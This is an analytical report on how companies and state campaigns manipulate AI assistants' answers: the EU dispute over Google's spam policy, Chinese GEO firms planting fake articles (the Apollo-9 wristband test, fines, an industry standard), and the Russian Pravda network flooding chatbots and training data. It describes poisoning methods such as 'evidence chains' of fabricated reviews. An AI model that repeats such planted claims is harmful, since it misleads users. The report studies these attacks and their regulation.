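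Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* explains the policy with the example of a dubious payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its pages. Readers think they are dealing with the respected site, and ranking systems treat the pages as that site's own. Google argues that letting such deals succeed also hurts honest websites that compete with their own content.

Publishers objected that the policy punished ordinary business. ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the Commission, and European publishers' associations had raised similar concerns. *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports two grievances described by Richard Reeves, who runs a British trade association for online publishers. Publishers did not know how much freelance work they could safely use, because Google treated freelancers as third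 parties. One publisher also dropped its outside coupon suppliers as soon as Google announced the policy and did all the work in-house, but Google penalized it anyway. ActMeraki's lawyer, Thomas Höppner, suspected a commercial motive because Google launched its own coupon services after penalizing its rivals.

The Commission opened an investigation into Google's Search spam policy in November 2025. According to Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026), it considered the policy a threat to a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Google replied that the investigation was misguided and that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim. PPC Land also quotes Lofgren, a critic of the big publishers, who complained that they got an investigation protecting their spam revenue when small sites ruined by Google's updates had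 got only a meeting.

Facing a possible fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, Google changed the policy in August 2026. Penalties imposed by human reviewers under the policy no longer affect the results shown to people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), but they still apply elsewhere. In the EEA, Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that "unfairly penalised publishers", according to Outlook Business' *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules In Europe After EU Antitrust Probe*. Google still reviews sites under the policy and can still separate their pages, so "repeal" is too strong. Regnier added that the Commission would monitor how Google applies the new version.

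Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) still warns that an overbroad reading of the DMA could keep the company from dealing with "real threats to the integrity of our search results". How much the change helps the tracker company depends on where its ranking appears. If it pays a well-known newspaper's website to host the ranking, Google can demote that section of the site in Geneva, which is outside the EEA. In Lyon, Google can only separate the section, and it says a separated section does not immediately lose the main site's ranking signals. A company selling a new tracker before Christmas could profit from the delay.

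The change does not protect false content as such, however. Google can still use its rules against fraud and paid links in the EEA, and a ranking based on invented tests may break the fraud rules. Google's argument is stronger for paid articles that contain nothing false. A search engine has fewer other rules to use against them, and an assistant may give them extra weight because of the newspaper's name.

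The publishers seem to have won something outside Europe too. Google's revised guidance, which applies worldwide, lists four factors that reviewers may consider: whether the content looks like the rest of the site, whether it matches the site's quality, who claims authorship, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. Google says it would probably leave alone a freelancer's cooking column with affiliate links. Outside the EEA, it would probably act against an anonymous article about CBD oil on a business publication's site, copied from a marketplace and with no commercial disclosure. The tracker ranking looks much more like the CBD article, so a policy narrow enough to allow the cooking column could still apply to the ranking.

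Nobody in the dispute has published a measurement of how much paid content gets through as a result. The same page can now rank differently depending on where the searcher is (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*), so researchers could investigate by asking AI Overviews the same shopping questions in Lyon and Geneva and comparing the sources. They would have to include pages that had never received a penalty, because local results also differ for unrelated reasons.

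### Two sets of proposals for reform

Çetin and colleagues wrote their proposals for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, before ChatGPT's status under the DSA was decided. They want the Commission to explain how the DSA and the AI Act fit together, and who is responsible when one company makes the model and another runs the assistant. They also want providers to disclose how their assistants choose and credit sources, and independent researchers to have access to usage data. ChatGPT's designation should achieve some of this. Their most practical remaining idea is to apply the DSA's notice-and-action system to AI search. A rival tracker maker could then report the false ranking to OpenAI, which would have to investigate.

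The main objection is that this system was built for content that users post and a platform stores. Microsoft has argued that Bing's AI answers are neither posted by users nor stored, so there is nothing to take down. Calling an assistant an intermediary could also help its provider, because the DSA shields intermediaries from some liability for other people's content. Çetin and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI might claim this protection for a sentence its own model wrote. It would be safer to apply notices to the web pages an assistant retrieves and give its answers no such protection. OpenAI already removes fraudulent sites from ChatGPT's search index, so acting on reports about sources is feasible.

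France's telecoms regulator, Arcep, starts from a different concern, which is that a few assistants could decide what people find on the internet. Its chairwoman, Laure de La Raudière, compares an assistant to a newsagent who picks your newspaper for you and may have signed contracts you know nothing about. Arcep's *Generative AI* (2026) makes six recommendations:

- Reaffirm the principle of an open internet for generative AI.
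- Develop open protocols between AI services and the sites and apps they use.
- Set fair conditions for using and promoting other people's content.
- Use existing laws, including the DMA and the DSA, to keep AI services open.
- Support services that outsiders can inspect and assess.
- Give users more control over the AI services they use.

Better inspection would help most with the tracker ranking, because Arcep finds that the criteria assistants use to select sources remain largely opaque. Publishing them in full would also help the agency that placed the ranking, so regulators and vetted researchers may need to see more than the public does.

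A more basic objection to the recommendations on openness is that a duty to treat publishers equally makes it riskier for an assistant to ignore the paid section of a newspaper's website, as Google's dispute with the Commission showed. Arcep suggests that AI services could borrow such a duty from the French rules for digital newsstands, which must carry political and general news publications on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms if the publishers ask. Opening up services can also affect privacy. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open Android features to competing assistants and to share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI services that search the web. Google has appealed, and in *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) Macfarlanes expects the case to test where demands for openness must give way to users' privacy and commercial practicality.

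OpenAI could eventually face the same limits as Google. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission might also designate ChatGPT a gatekeeper under the DMA, if it meets that law's separate and more demanding test. OpenAI would then have to reduce manipulation under the DSA while showing under the DMA that its methods were fair to the publishers whose pages it excluded.

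## China: an invented wristband, fines for GEO firms and an industry standard

Chinese regulators have fined companies that sell influence over AI answers. The fines came after the 2026 consumer-rights gala on China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, showed how a fitness wristband that didn't exist got into the recommendations of two AI assistants. The gala airs every 15 March and exposes companies that cheat their customers. New rules or enforcement campaigns often follow it, according to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (2026).

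### The Apollo-9 test

For CCTV's test, an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site, invented a wristband named Apollo-9, and entered features such as "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". According to the fullest account, by Chen Guici of the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, the program then wrote more than ten promotional articles that included all the false features. It also made up customer praise and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry.

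The program then posted two of the articles to accounts that the insider had ready. Two hours later, he asked an assistant what the Apollo-9 was like. The assistant repeated the invented features and concluded that the wristband suited older users and people interested in health. This was the easier half of the test because the Apollo-9, like the BBC's hot-dog champion, had no competition.

Over three days, the insider used the program to publish 11 more articles: eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. This time he asked for smart health wristbands in general, and two assistants placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their recommendations. Many real companies make such wristbands, so this is more worrying than the case of Burke's invented deodorant, which had appeared only in answers to narrow questions.

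Some reports merge the two stages. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that two assistants recommended the wristband within hours, but Chen Guici and *Faked Data Fools AI* (City News Service, 2026) both place those recommendations after the three days of further posting. None of these accounts names the assistants or gives the number the insider tried or how often he asked, so the test's success rate is unknown. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, points out that the test was also a demonstration staged for television.

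A separate test makes CCTV's result more believable. The day before the gala, the news site The Paper reported that its journalists had given a GEO firm the details of an invented cosmetic clinic and a few AI-generated pictures, and paid 100 yuan (about $15). According to Sing Tao Headline, half a day later one major assistant put the clinic first in its list of reliable clinics in a district of Wuxi and described it as a local business with 22 years of experience. Few pages compare clinics in a single district, so this was another easy target. But the journalists also posed as a heart supplement maker that had gone out of business. Less than four hours after they paid, an assistant ranked the supplement above well-known brands such as Swisse.

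The AI companies' replies are hard to interpret. Cheng reports that ByteDance said the problem did not affect its assistant, Doubao, and that Alibaba said the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected. World Journal's *315晚會打假* attributes similar replies to the assistants and adds one from DeepSeek, which says that "as an AI model" it could in principle be affected. That sounds like a chatbot's answer to a reporter, in which case it isn't evidence of what the company has found. Alibaba's reply also leaves out retrieval, which can give the model a false article without changing the model itself.

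### How sellers describe the trade

Sellers of these services spoke openly to CCTV. The operator of the Liqing software said that everyone in GEO was "poisoning" and that clients came for that. Li, the founder of another firm, said that businesses loved the service and used it while hoping their competitors would not.

A general manager named Wang said his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get any of them into the top three on any assistant. He called his method building an "evidence chain". An assistant that finds the same claim in several places may treat the agreement as confirmation, so the firm puts the claim in all of them. Wang was advertising his company, and CCTV's test showed only that two assistants recommended one product at least once.

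The services are cheap. Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one vendor charged 3,600 yuan (about $520) to optimize a single keyword for three months and promised results within seven working days. Other three-month subscriptions cost up to 32,800 yuan, according to the China Media Project.

Some firms also offer to suppress bad reviews. A leading provider told Chen Guici that it checked all its articles and published nothing false. It also said that if an assistant mentioned complaints about a client, such as slow service, it could bury them under batches of positive articles. With the client's authorization, it could also report the original posts to the platform to try to get them deleted. Even if every article were accurate, users would get a less accurate picture of the company than before.

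### Two fines of 50,000 yuan

In March, Cheng reported that China had no rules specific to GEO. Regulators could still use older laws. The Advertising Law bans false claims and requires advertisements to be recognisable to consumers as advertising, and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans false or misleading commercial publicity.

Shen Cheng, a partner at the law firm JunHe, told Chen Guici that the law does not settle whether articles written for assistants count as advertising. Shen compared the situation to the early days of paid search, before rules classified paid results as advertising and required a label. Those rules followed the death of Wei Zexi, a student with a rare cancer who had found a hospital near the top of Baidu's results and spent nearly 200,000 yuan on a treatment that doctors abroad had long abandoned.

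The first known fine went to Baifu Technology, a GEO firm in Beijing's Chaoyang district. Inspectors from the local market regulator visited on 21 May 2026 and found six award plaques on the office wall, including one for the most influential brand in China's GEO industry. The company had bought them for 2,400 yuan. These details come from a China Consumer News report that Bandao reprinted as *6块荣誉牌匾是假的* ("Six honorary plaques are fake", 2026).

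Baifu's website claimed that Doubao ranked the company first and showed a made-up AI answer giving it a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. Baifu had adapted these figures from competitors' publicity and used media brokers to place them on several platforms, hoping to raise its own ranking in AI answers. It sold the same service to clients. It had Doubao and another assistant, Yuanbao, write articles for them, which the brokers then placed, and its contracts promised a top-three or top-five ranking.

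The regulator found that Baifu had violated Article 9 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and several provisions of the rules on online unfair competition. It ordered Baifu to stop and fined it 50,000 yuan (about $7,400). In its apology, Baifu said the case concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no client. But the inspectors had recorded that Baifu did not check whether its clients' articles were true and could not supply evidence that they were.

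IT Home, a technology news site, reported on 10 October that Shenzhen's market regulator had fined a second, unnamed firm the same amount. The firm used a "GEO analysis system" to question assistants and find out what kind of content they picked up. It then invented industry scores of that kind and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false publicity under Article 9 and under Article 8 of the online rules. The offence was inventing the scores, so the decision does not make it illegal to study what assistants tend to cite.

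For comparison, the national market regulator's February 2026 list of AI cases includes a 200,000 yuan fine against a company that supplied automated calling software to loan brokers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 200’000 fine against Shanghai Qiaopin*. Another entry in the same database records a 30,000 yuan fine against a Hangzhou media company for deceptive advertising. Neither case involved GEO. There is also no known fine against a law firm for GEO, although lawyers advertise and clients can rarely check a firm's claims about its record.

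### What a regulator has to prove

Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue that existing law already covers invented rankings, scores and expert reviews. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (Chen and Zhu, 2026), an article on the line between optimization and poisoning, they write that people exaggerate how unclear the law on GEO is. The regulator has to prove different things for different accusations.

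If the maker of a real wristband pays a GEO firm to publish a ranking based on invented customer scores, the regulator has to show that the ranking was false or misleading and that the two companies were responsible for it to establish false advertising. It doesn't have to show that an assistant repeated the ranking or that anyone bought a wristband because of it. The assistant's answers matter only for judging how far the claim spread, how much harm it did and how large the penalty should be.

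Chinese law also prohibits using data, algorithms or other technical means to obstruct or damage another company's online service, but this is much harder to prove. Chen and Zhu point out that when an assistant cites a false article, the service has not necessarily been obstructed or damaged. The regulator would have to show what the firm did, how, and what effect this had on the service. One bad answer isn't enough, because answers vary from run to run. Chen and Zhu suggest combining repeated tests over different periods with records of unusual citations and the GEO firm's own logs of what it published and where.

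Lian Yunbo, the researcher who compared poisoned sources to a doctored reference room, told Beijing Youth Daily that such evidence is hard to collect because each article may look like ordinary promotion. The pattern becomes visible only when someone looks at all the articles together, and by then the assistant's answer may have returned to normal.

IT Home says the Chaoyang regulator found that Baifu had disrupted the normal operation of AI search products, which would go further than a finding of false advertising. But the longer account of the case mentions no such finding and no tests of AI answers, so it would be unwise to treat Baifu's fine as a precedent on interference.

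This approach makes the worst cases fairly easy to punish, because an inspector who finds an invented market share need not look further. It does little about articles that are true but one-sided. Chen and Zhu give the example of a company that floods several platforms with selected facts, none of them plainly false, until assistants start to recommend it. They say the outcome would depend on the evidence and on which provision the regulator applies.

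Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes a broader test under which GEO should be truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate. An accurate article with a hidden sponsor would fail on transparency, which again raises Shen's question of whether such an article is an advertisement.

### Client, GEO firm, platform and provider

Chen and Zhu divide responsibility according to how much control each party had, what it gained, what it could foresee and whether it was at fault. In the wristband example, their approach would work roughly as follows:

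- **The client** normally bears the main responsibility if it asked for the invented scores, or knew about them and let the GEO firm go ahead.
- **The GEO firm** can be liable in its own right if it invented the scores, or knew that the client wanted fakes and helped. It cannot escape by saying that it only provided a technical service.
- **The content platform** that carried the ranking must manage content and deal with illegal material, as far as its legal status and practical abilities require.
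- **The AI provider** is not automatically liable for citing the ranking, and it is not automatically excused because its technology is neutral.

The client and the GEO firm can both be liable, which addresses some of the blame-shifting that Beijing Youth Daily described. The AI provider's liability is still the least clear. Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer who spoke to 21st Century Business Herald after the gala, would excuse a provider that could not recognise the false pages it picked up and acted promptly after a complaint. He would hold it jointly liable for the additional harm if it ignored obvious warnings, such as a sudden flood of articles about one unknown product.

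Zhang bases this on China's 2023 measures on generative AI. Article 7 requires providers to take effective steps to improve the quality of their training data, and Article 14 requires them to act on illegal content they discover and to report it. Article 7 fits the Apollo-9 case poorly, because the articles about it were only hours or days old when assistants repeated them, so they had almost certainly come through retrieval, not training data. Chen and Zhu are more careful, treating the handling of training data as an existing duty but the screening of retrieved sources as something providers could develop further, depending on the service and its risks.

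They also argue that deleting the original article is not enough, because copies on other sites can keep the claim in circulation. They say a company that has been caught should contact those sites, and that regulators should judge the result by repeated tests, without expecting the claim to disappear from every answer. Their first practical priority is for everyone in the chain to keep records.

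### A judgment about fake posts

*AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan in damages over fake product recommendations. The companies ran an AI writing tool that could produce a recommendation in the platform's style with one click. Paid memberships cost 40 to 168 yuan. The case was not about poisoned AI answers.

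The companies argued that their tool was neutral. Zhang Zongbin, an assistant judge at the court, replied that a neutral technology can still be used in a way that isn't neutral. The tool targeted one platform and encouraged people to post about experiences they had never had. The platform had spent years and a lot of money building a collection of genuine recommendations, and the court held that the Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects the platform's competitive interest in that collection.

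AI wrote the false posts in this case, which were meant to fool the platform's human readers. The court did not have to consider whether any assistant had cited them. The judgment could still matter for GEO because assistants retrieve posts like these. A social platform full of invented wristband reviews could make much the same complaint against the GEO firm that wrote them. An AI provider would find it harder to make that complaint because it would have to show damage to its own service.

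### Campaigns, guidelines and a possible whitelist

National regulators have mostly responded with guidance and campaigns. In April the market regulator issued a circular on internet advertising, promising better monitoring technology and closer attention to new kinds of business, according to Lexis China's *SAMR to Deepen the Governance of the Internet Advertising Ecosystem* (2026).

On 3 June the same regulator published a guide to advertisements that cite outside data. Chinese law generally bans words such as "best" in advertising, with some exceptions. *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* (Li Yufeng, Ni Qing and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, 2026) explains that the guide closes a common loophole, in which a company invents a category small enough for it to lead. A claim to be "first" in sales now falls outside the relevant exception if it covers an area smaller than a province or a category narrower than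 the official industry classifications. "Number one health wristband for pensioners in Wuxi" would exceed both limits. GEO firms produce many such titles, but the guide applies only where their articles count as advertisements.

The internet regulator began a four-month campaign against AI misuse on 30 April. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reports that the first phase covered data poisoning, unregistered models and weak labelling of AI-generated content. The official English announcement, Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), put more weight on disinformation, harm to minors and low-quality AI content. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), which appears to describe the same campaign, reports that the authorities removed or penalized 5.6 million posts, 49,000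 accounts and 2,400 apps. These figures don't show how many cases involved attempts to change an assistant's answers.

A second, more specific campaign was announced on 6 November and is due to last two months. It targets health rumours, and its listed abuses include getting AI models to produce and spread false death rates, survival rates or scientific data to sell supplements. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办部署开展“清朗·整治科普健康类网络谣言”专项行动* (2026), platforms must improve their detection of AI-generated health rumours, and regulators will publish typical cases.

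Some people want the state to go further and list the sources that assistants may trust. Song Xiangqing of the Commerce Economy Association of China recommended such a whitelist to Cheng, and Beijing Youth Daily reports similar calls from journalists and academics. An executive at People's Daily Online told the newspaper that the gala had been good for the news media, because assistants would come to prefer carefully edited sources. News organizations stand to gain from being on such a list.

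A whitelist would stop some fakes from throwaway accounts. But an employee of a GEO firm told Beijing Youth Daily that paid articles on news sites are one of the firm's two main channels, because assistants give established media more weight. A whitelist that included those sites would make the paid articles more valuable.

The China Media Project also objects on political grounds, arguing that officials have made "AI poisoning" part of the Communist Party's language about ideological threats, and that real harm to consumers helps to justify much broader controls. Four days before the gala, a senior political adviser had warned in the party's newspaper about AI risks including "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", a phrase associated with hostile Western influence. The state could use the same list that keeps out invented wristbands to control which account of a political event an assistant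 repeats.

### The industry's own standard

GEO firms had promised good behaviour before the gala. Chen Guici reports that 14 companies launched a joint initiative in November 2025 and ten signed safety commitments in February 2026, a month before the gala. The day after the broadcast, several more firms issued statements. One of them, ABKE, said it did not offer services for "brainwashing AI" or for raising a client's ranking within a week, according to United Daily News' *廣告變AI引用內容*.

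In September 2026 the China Association of Commercial Advertising published a five-part standard for GEO. Search Engine Journal stresses that the standard is voluntary and has no legal force of its own. However, clients can write it into contracts and regulators can refer to it. Dozens of organizations helped draft it, including the French advertising group Publicis and the owners of platforms where GEO firms place articles, such as Zhihu and Sohu.

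| Part | Subject | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions | What GEO is and how it differs from SEO |
| 2 | Assessing vendors | Grades from A to D, with a "one-vote veto" |
| 3 | Pricing and measurement | Formulas for results, and a minimum of 30 runs |
| 4 | Trusted sources | Quality ratings, stricter rules for regulated industries, duties to correct errors |
| 5 | Process and security | Banned tactics, audit trails, contract terms |

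The standard is clearest on what vendors may promise. They may not promise effects that the technology cannot deliver, such as "absolute control of model output" or "100% screen dominance". Every contract must state the scope, timetable, deliverables and acceptance criteria, and include an appendix listing what the vendor cannot promise. Wang's guarantee of a top-three place on any assistant would be hard to reconcile with these rules, and Baifu's contracts probably would be too.

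Part 3 also requires vendors to calculate the visibility rate only from questions about a category, such as which health wristband is best. It excludes questions that already name the client, which are an easy way to make results look good. Under that rule, CCTV's result after three days would count but its two-hour result would not.

The audit trails in Part 5 could be the most useful provision for a regulator. If a GEO firm records which articles it placed, where and for whom, investigators can connect a batch of innocent-looking articles to one client. Chen and Zhu asked for such logs a month later. Part 4's duties to correct errors also address their worry about claims that persist after the original page is gone. But a firm that invents customer scores is unlikely to adopt a voluntary standard, or to keep honest records of breaking it.

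Search Engine Journal suspects that the industry wrote the standard to get ahead of stricter government rules, save the name "GEO" after the scandal, and give buyers a way to compare vendors. It also notes that the standard protects legitimate public relations and paid media as much as it restricts manipulation. Paid articles are a large part of what these firms sell, so they were unlikely to write a standard against them.

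### Small fines in a market nobody can measure

Estimates of the size of the Chinese GEO market, in billions of yuan, differ enormously:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iiMedia, reported by Lv | | 34.9 | 94.2 |
| Frost & Sullivan, reported by Chen Guici | | | over 18 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reported by Chen Guici | over 4.2 | | |
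| Analysys | | 0.25 | 3 |

iiMedia's figure for 2025 is about 140 times the one Analysys gives in *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026), so the two must be counting very different things. The middle figure, 4.2 billion yuan, is also uncertain, because Lü Benfu, writing on the Global Times website, gives the same amount and the same 38% growth rate for 2025 instead of 2024. All these figures include honest GEO, so none measures the deceptive part of the trade.

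The fines total 100,000 yuan, about 1/30,000 of the lowest market forecast for 2026, so they look small whichever estimate is right. Comparing them with prices is more informative because it doesn't depend on a market estimate. At the 3,600 yuan per keyword that Lv reports, a GEO firm would earn back a 50,000 yuan fine by optimizing 14 keywords for three months, before costs. The publicity may hurt a firm more than the fine if its name comes out, but the Shenzhen firm's name did not.

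There are few enforcement cases. Fu Zhong, the former prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily that enforcement requires legal, media and platform expertise, and that local officials are still learning about this kind of promotion.

Three months after the gala, Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade had "never disappeared" and that the exposure had brought it to more people's attention. Instead of offering to influence a model's answers, sellers now offered to improve "the accuracy of brand cognition" or to manage a client's sources. They followed the familiar process of asking the assistants about the client, publishing material, asking again, and counting the job as done once the client appeared.

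In late September, Yicai's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026) reported that 70% of medium-sized and large companies had put GEO into their marketing budgets and that deceptive GEO remained rampant. The budget figure doesn't measure deception, and the report gave no count to support the claim that it was rampant. The Shenzhen fine is firmer evidence, because regulators caught a firm inventing scores for assistants months after CCTV had shown viewers how it was done. In its apology, Baifu assured clients that the penalty would not affect the delivery of their projects.

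## State campaigns aimed at chatbots: the Pravda network and a registered contract

Governments and their contractors use much the same methods as GEO firms, but to influence what chatbots say about wars rather than products. The two best-documented campaigns differ in how clear their purpose is. The Pravda network republishes Russian propaganda on a huge scale. Researchers traced it to a company in Crimea, but they disagree about its purpose and its effect on AI. Clock Tower X, an American firm working for Israel, stated in a contract it filed with the US government that it aimed to influence chatbots.

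### Millions of articles and few readers

*Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, describes 193 websites with pro-Russian content. VIGINUM found that the sites shared a layout, outside links and an address on a Russian server. They first covered local news in Russia and Ukraine. The day after Russia invaded in February 2022, they turned to the occupied territories, and later to Western countries that support Ukraine. Sites under the name Pravda, Russian for "truth", followed in June 2023, according to the Slovenian government's *The network of fake Pravda sites* (2025).

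VIGINUM attributed the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reached the same conclusion in *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), based on archived copies of the earliest sites that show the company's logo.

The network copies and translates content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and does no reporting of its own. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, researchers from the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, count 182 domains and subdomains aimed at at least 74 countries and regions. The project estimates that the network publishes about 20,000 articles every two days, or 3.6 million a year. The estimate is probably too low because the sample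 left out some of the most active sites.

The Pravda network's sites have very few readers. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), one English-language site gets about 955 visitors a month, while the Russian state broadcaster RT gets 14.4 million. The network's 67 Telegram channels have an average of 43 followers.

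### Was AI the target?

The network's huge output and tiny audience are the main evidence that it is meant for machines. From these, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) concludes that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models. Eight days later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote that it had confirmed this aim. It quoted a speech to officials in Moscow that January in which John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda for Russia, said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The speech shows that people close to the Russian authorities had the idea, but NewsGuard does not say that Dougan runs the network, which copies his stories along with many others.

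The network turned to war propaganda in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't have started as a plan to influence ChatGPT, though its operators may have found that use for it later. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) explains that the sites also carry material from sanctioned Russian outlets to audiences those outlets can no longer reach. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the sites cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write. Kremlin campaigns also often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, according to *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). An output of 3.6 million articles would look impressive to whoever pays for the network.

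None of these investigations cites an internal document that mentions AI, so the claim that the network now targets AI models is an inference, though a reasonable one. The network's effect on chatbot answers is easier to study, because researchers can question the assistants directly.

### A third of answers or a twentieth

Two audits in the spring of 2025 produced very different headline figures.

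| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 questions, each asked eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% (151 answers) | 5% (21 answers) |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 12% (56) | 8% (34) |

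The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes that Ukraine's president blocked Donald Trump's social network. He had not, since the app was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten assistants repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it, and told the assistant to answer yes or no first, then give an explanation and sources.

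NewsGuard tested every claim in three ways: with a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone who wants to produce misinformation. Some of the malicious requests included instructions for getting around the model's safeguards. An assistant that complies with such a request has weak safeguards, but that doesn't show that the Pravda network influenced it. NewsGuard's report doesn't give separate rates for the three styles, so readers can't tell how often a neutral question got a false answer. It also doesn't give results for each assistant, and Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts.

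NewsGuard also scored more strictly, counting an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim and only urged caution. That is defensible, because a reader may remember the claim and forget the caution, but it makes NewsGuard's figure higher than a count of outright endorsements.

The two audits found much closer rates of links to Pravda sites, 8% in the Harvard-published study and 12% in the other. Three of the study's questions were general, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and never produced a Pravda link. Without those questions, the study's rate rises to 11%. The audits therefore roughly agree on how often assistants link to the network when asked about its more obscure stories, and disagree mainly on how often assistants endorse those stories.

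The averages also hide large differences between assistants. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 28 came from Copilot and six from Grok. Those 28 made up 27% of Copilot's answers, but Copilot rarely supported the false claim. Gemini never linked to the network, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so counting links is a poor way to measure which assistants repeat false claims. Gemini may have got the claims from training or other websites, or it may have guessed.

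Alyukov and colleagues conclude that assistants cite Pravda because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. If the network had successfully "groomed" the models, they argue, links would have appeared across all kinds of questions. The network also copies everything, rather than concentrating on obscure stories as it would if it were trying to exploit data voids.

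This explains well where the links appear, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. The BBC journalist's hot-dog page also filled a data void, and he meant it to influence assistants. But a network that copies everything will also fill many voids without aiming at any of them. The evidence is thin in any case, because the comparison rests on 13 English-language questions. Each was asked eight times, but repeating them doesn't add new questions (a later section covers what repetition can show). The researchers call the study preliminary.

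Neither audit measures how often ordinary people receive these claims. That depends on what people ask, which only the providers know. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregate figures on how people use chatbots, which would help more than another audit with questions written by researchers.

### The record up to 2026

Later tests suggest that the problem persisted but do not show a clear trend. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), found false claims in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year before. Over that year the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the rate among answered questions rose less, from about 26% to 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January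 2026. These audits cover false news in general and use new claims each time, so they can't show whether the Pravda network gained or lost influence. The Decoder reports that in one of them, six of ten chatbots presented as fact an invented story from the network about the speaker of Moldova's parliament.

The research group Policy Genome asked six assistants seven questions about Russian narratives and found that the language of the question also affected how likely they were to repeat disinformation, Euronews (2026) reported. An English-only audit, like that of Alyukov and colleagues, can miss this effect.

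In July 2026, the British think tank Demos tested how five AI models handled claims from another Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the organisation, which looks like a human rights group and is under US and EU sanctions. Demos put 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles to the models in English, French and German. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate side of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that a sanctioned organisation was the source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

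OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT, and Mistral replied that the researchers had tested a raw model instead of its finished assistant. These are fair objections to applying the 16.6% figure to today's users, but they don't explain why all five models treated a fake human rights group as a favourable source.

### What flooding can do in training

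A provider can block propaganda sites from retrieval, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them during training. This makes training the more worrying route, though there is less evidence that propaganda succeeds that way.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, the web archive that Google also searched for hidden instructions. Many developers train models on it. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000. Their share of the pages on a particular subject could be much larger if few other sites cover it.

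Developers filter the data they use, so a page in the archive may never reach a model. To test this, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it could supply the rest. The model reproduced a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The same test found no text from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although the archive had nearly 10,000 of its pages. The text of many sites in Glassbridge, a Chinese network, never reached the archive because the sites load it with a script that the crawler doesn't run.

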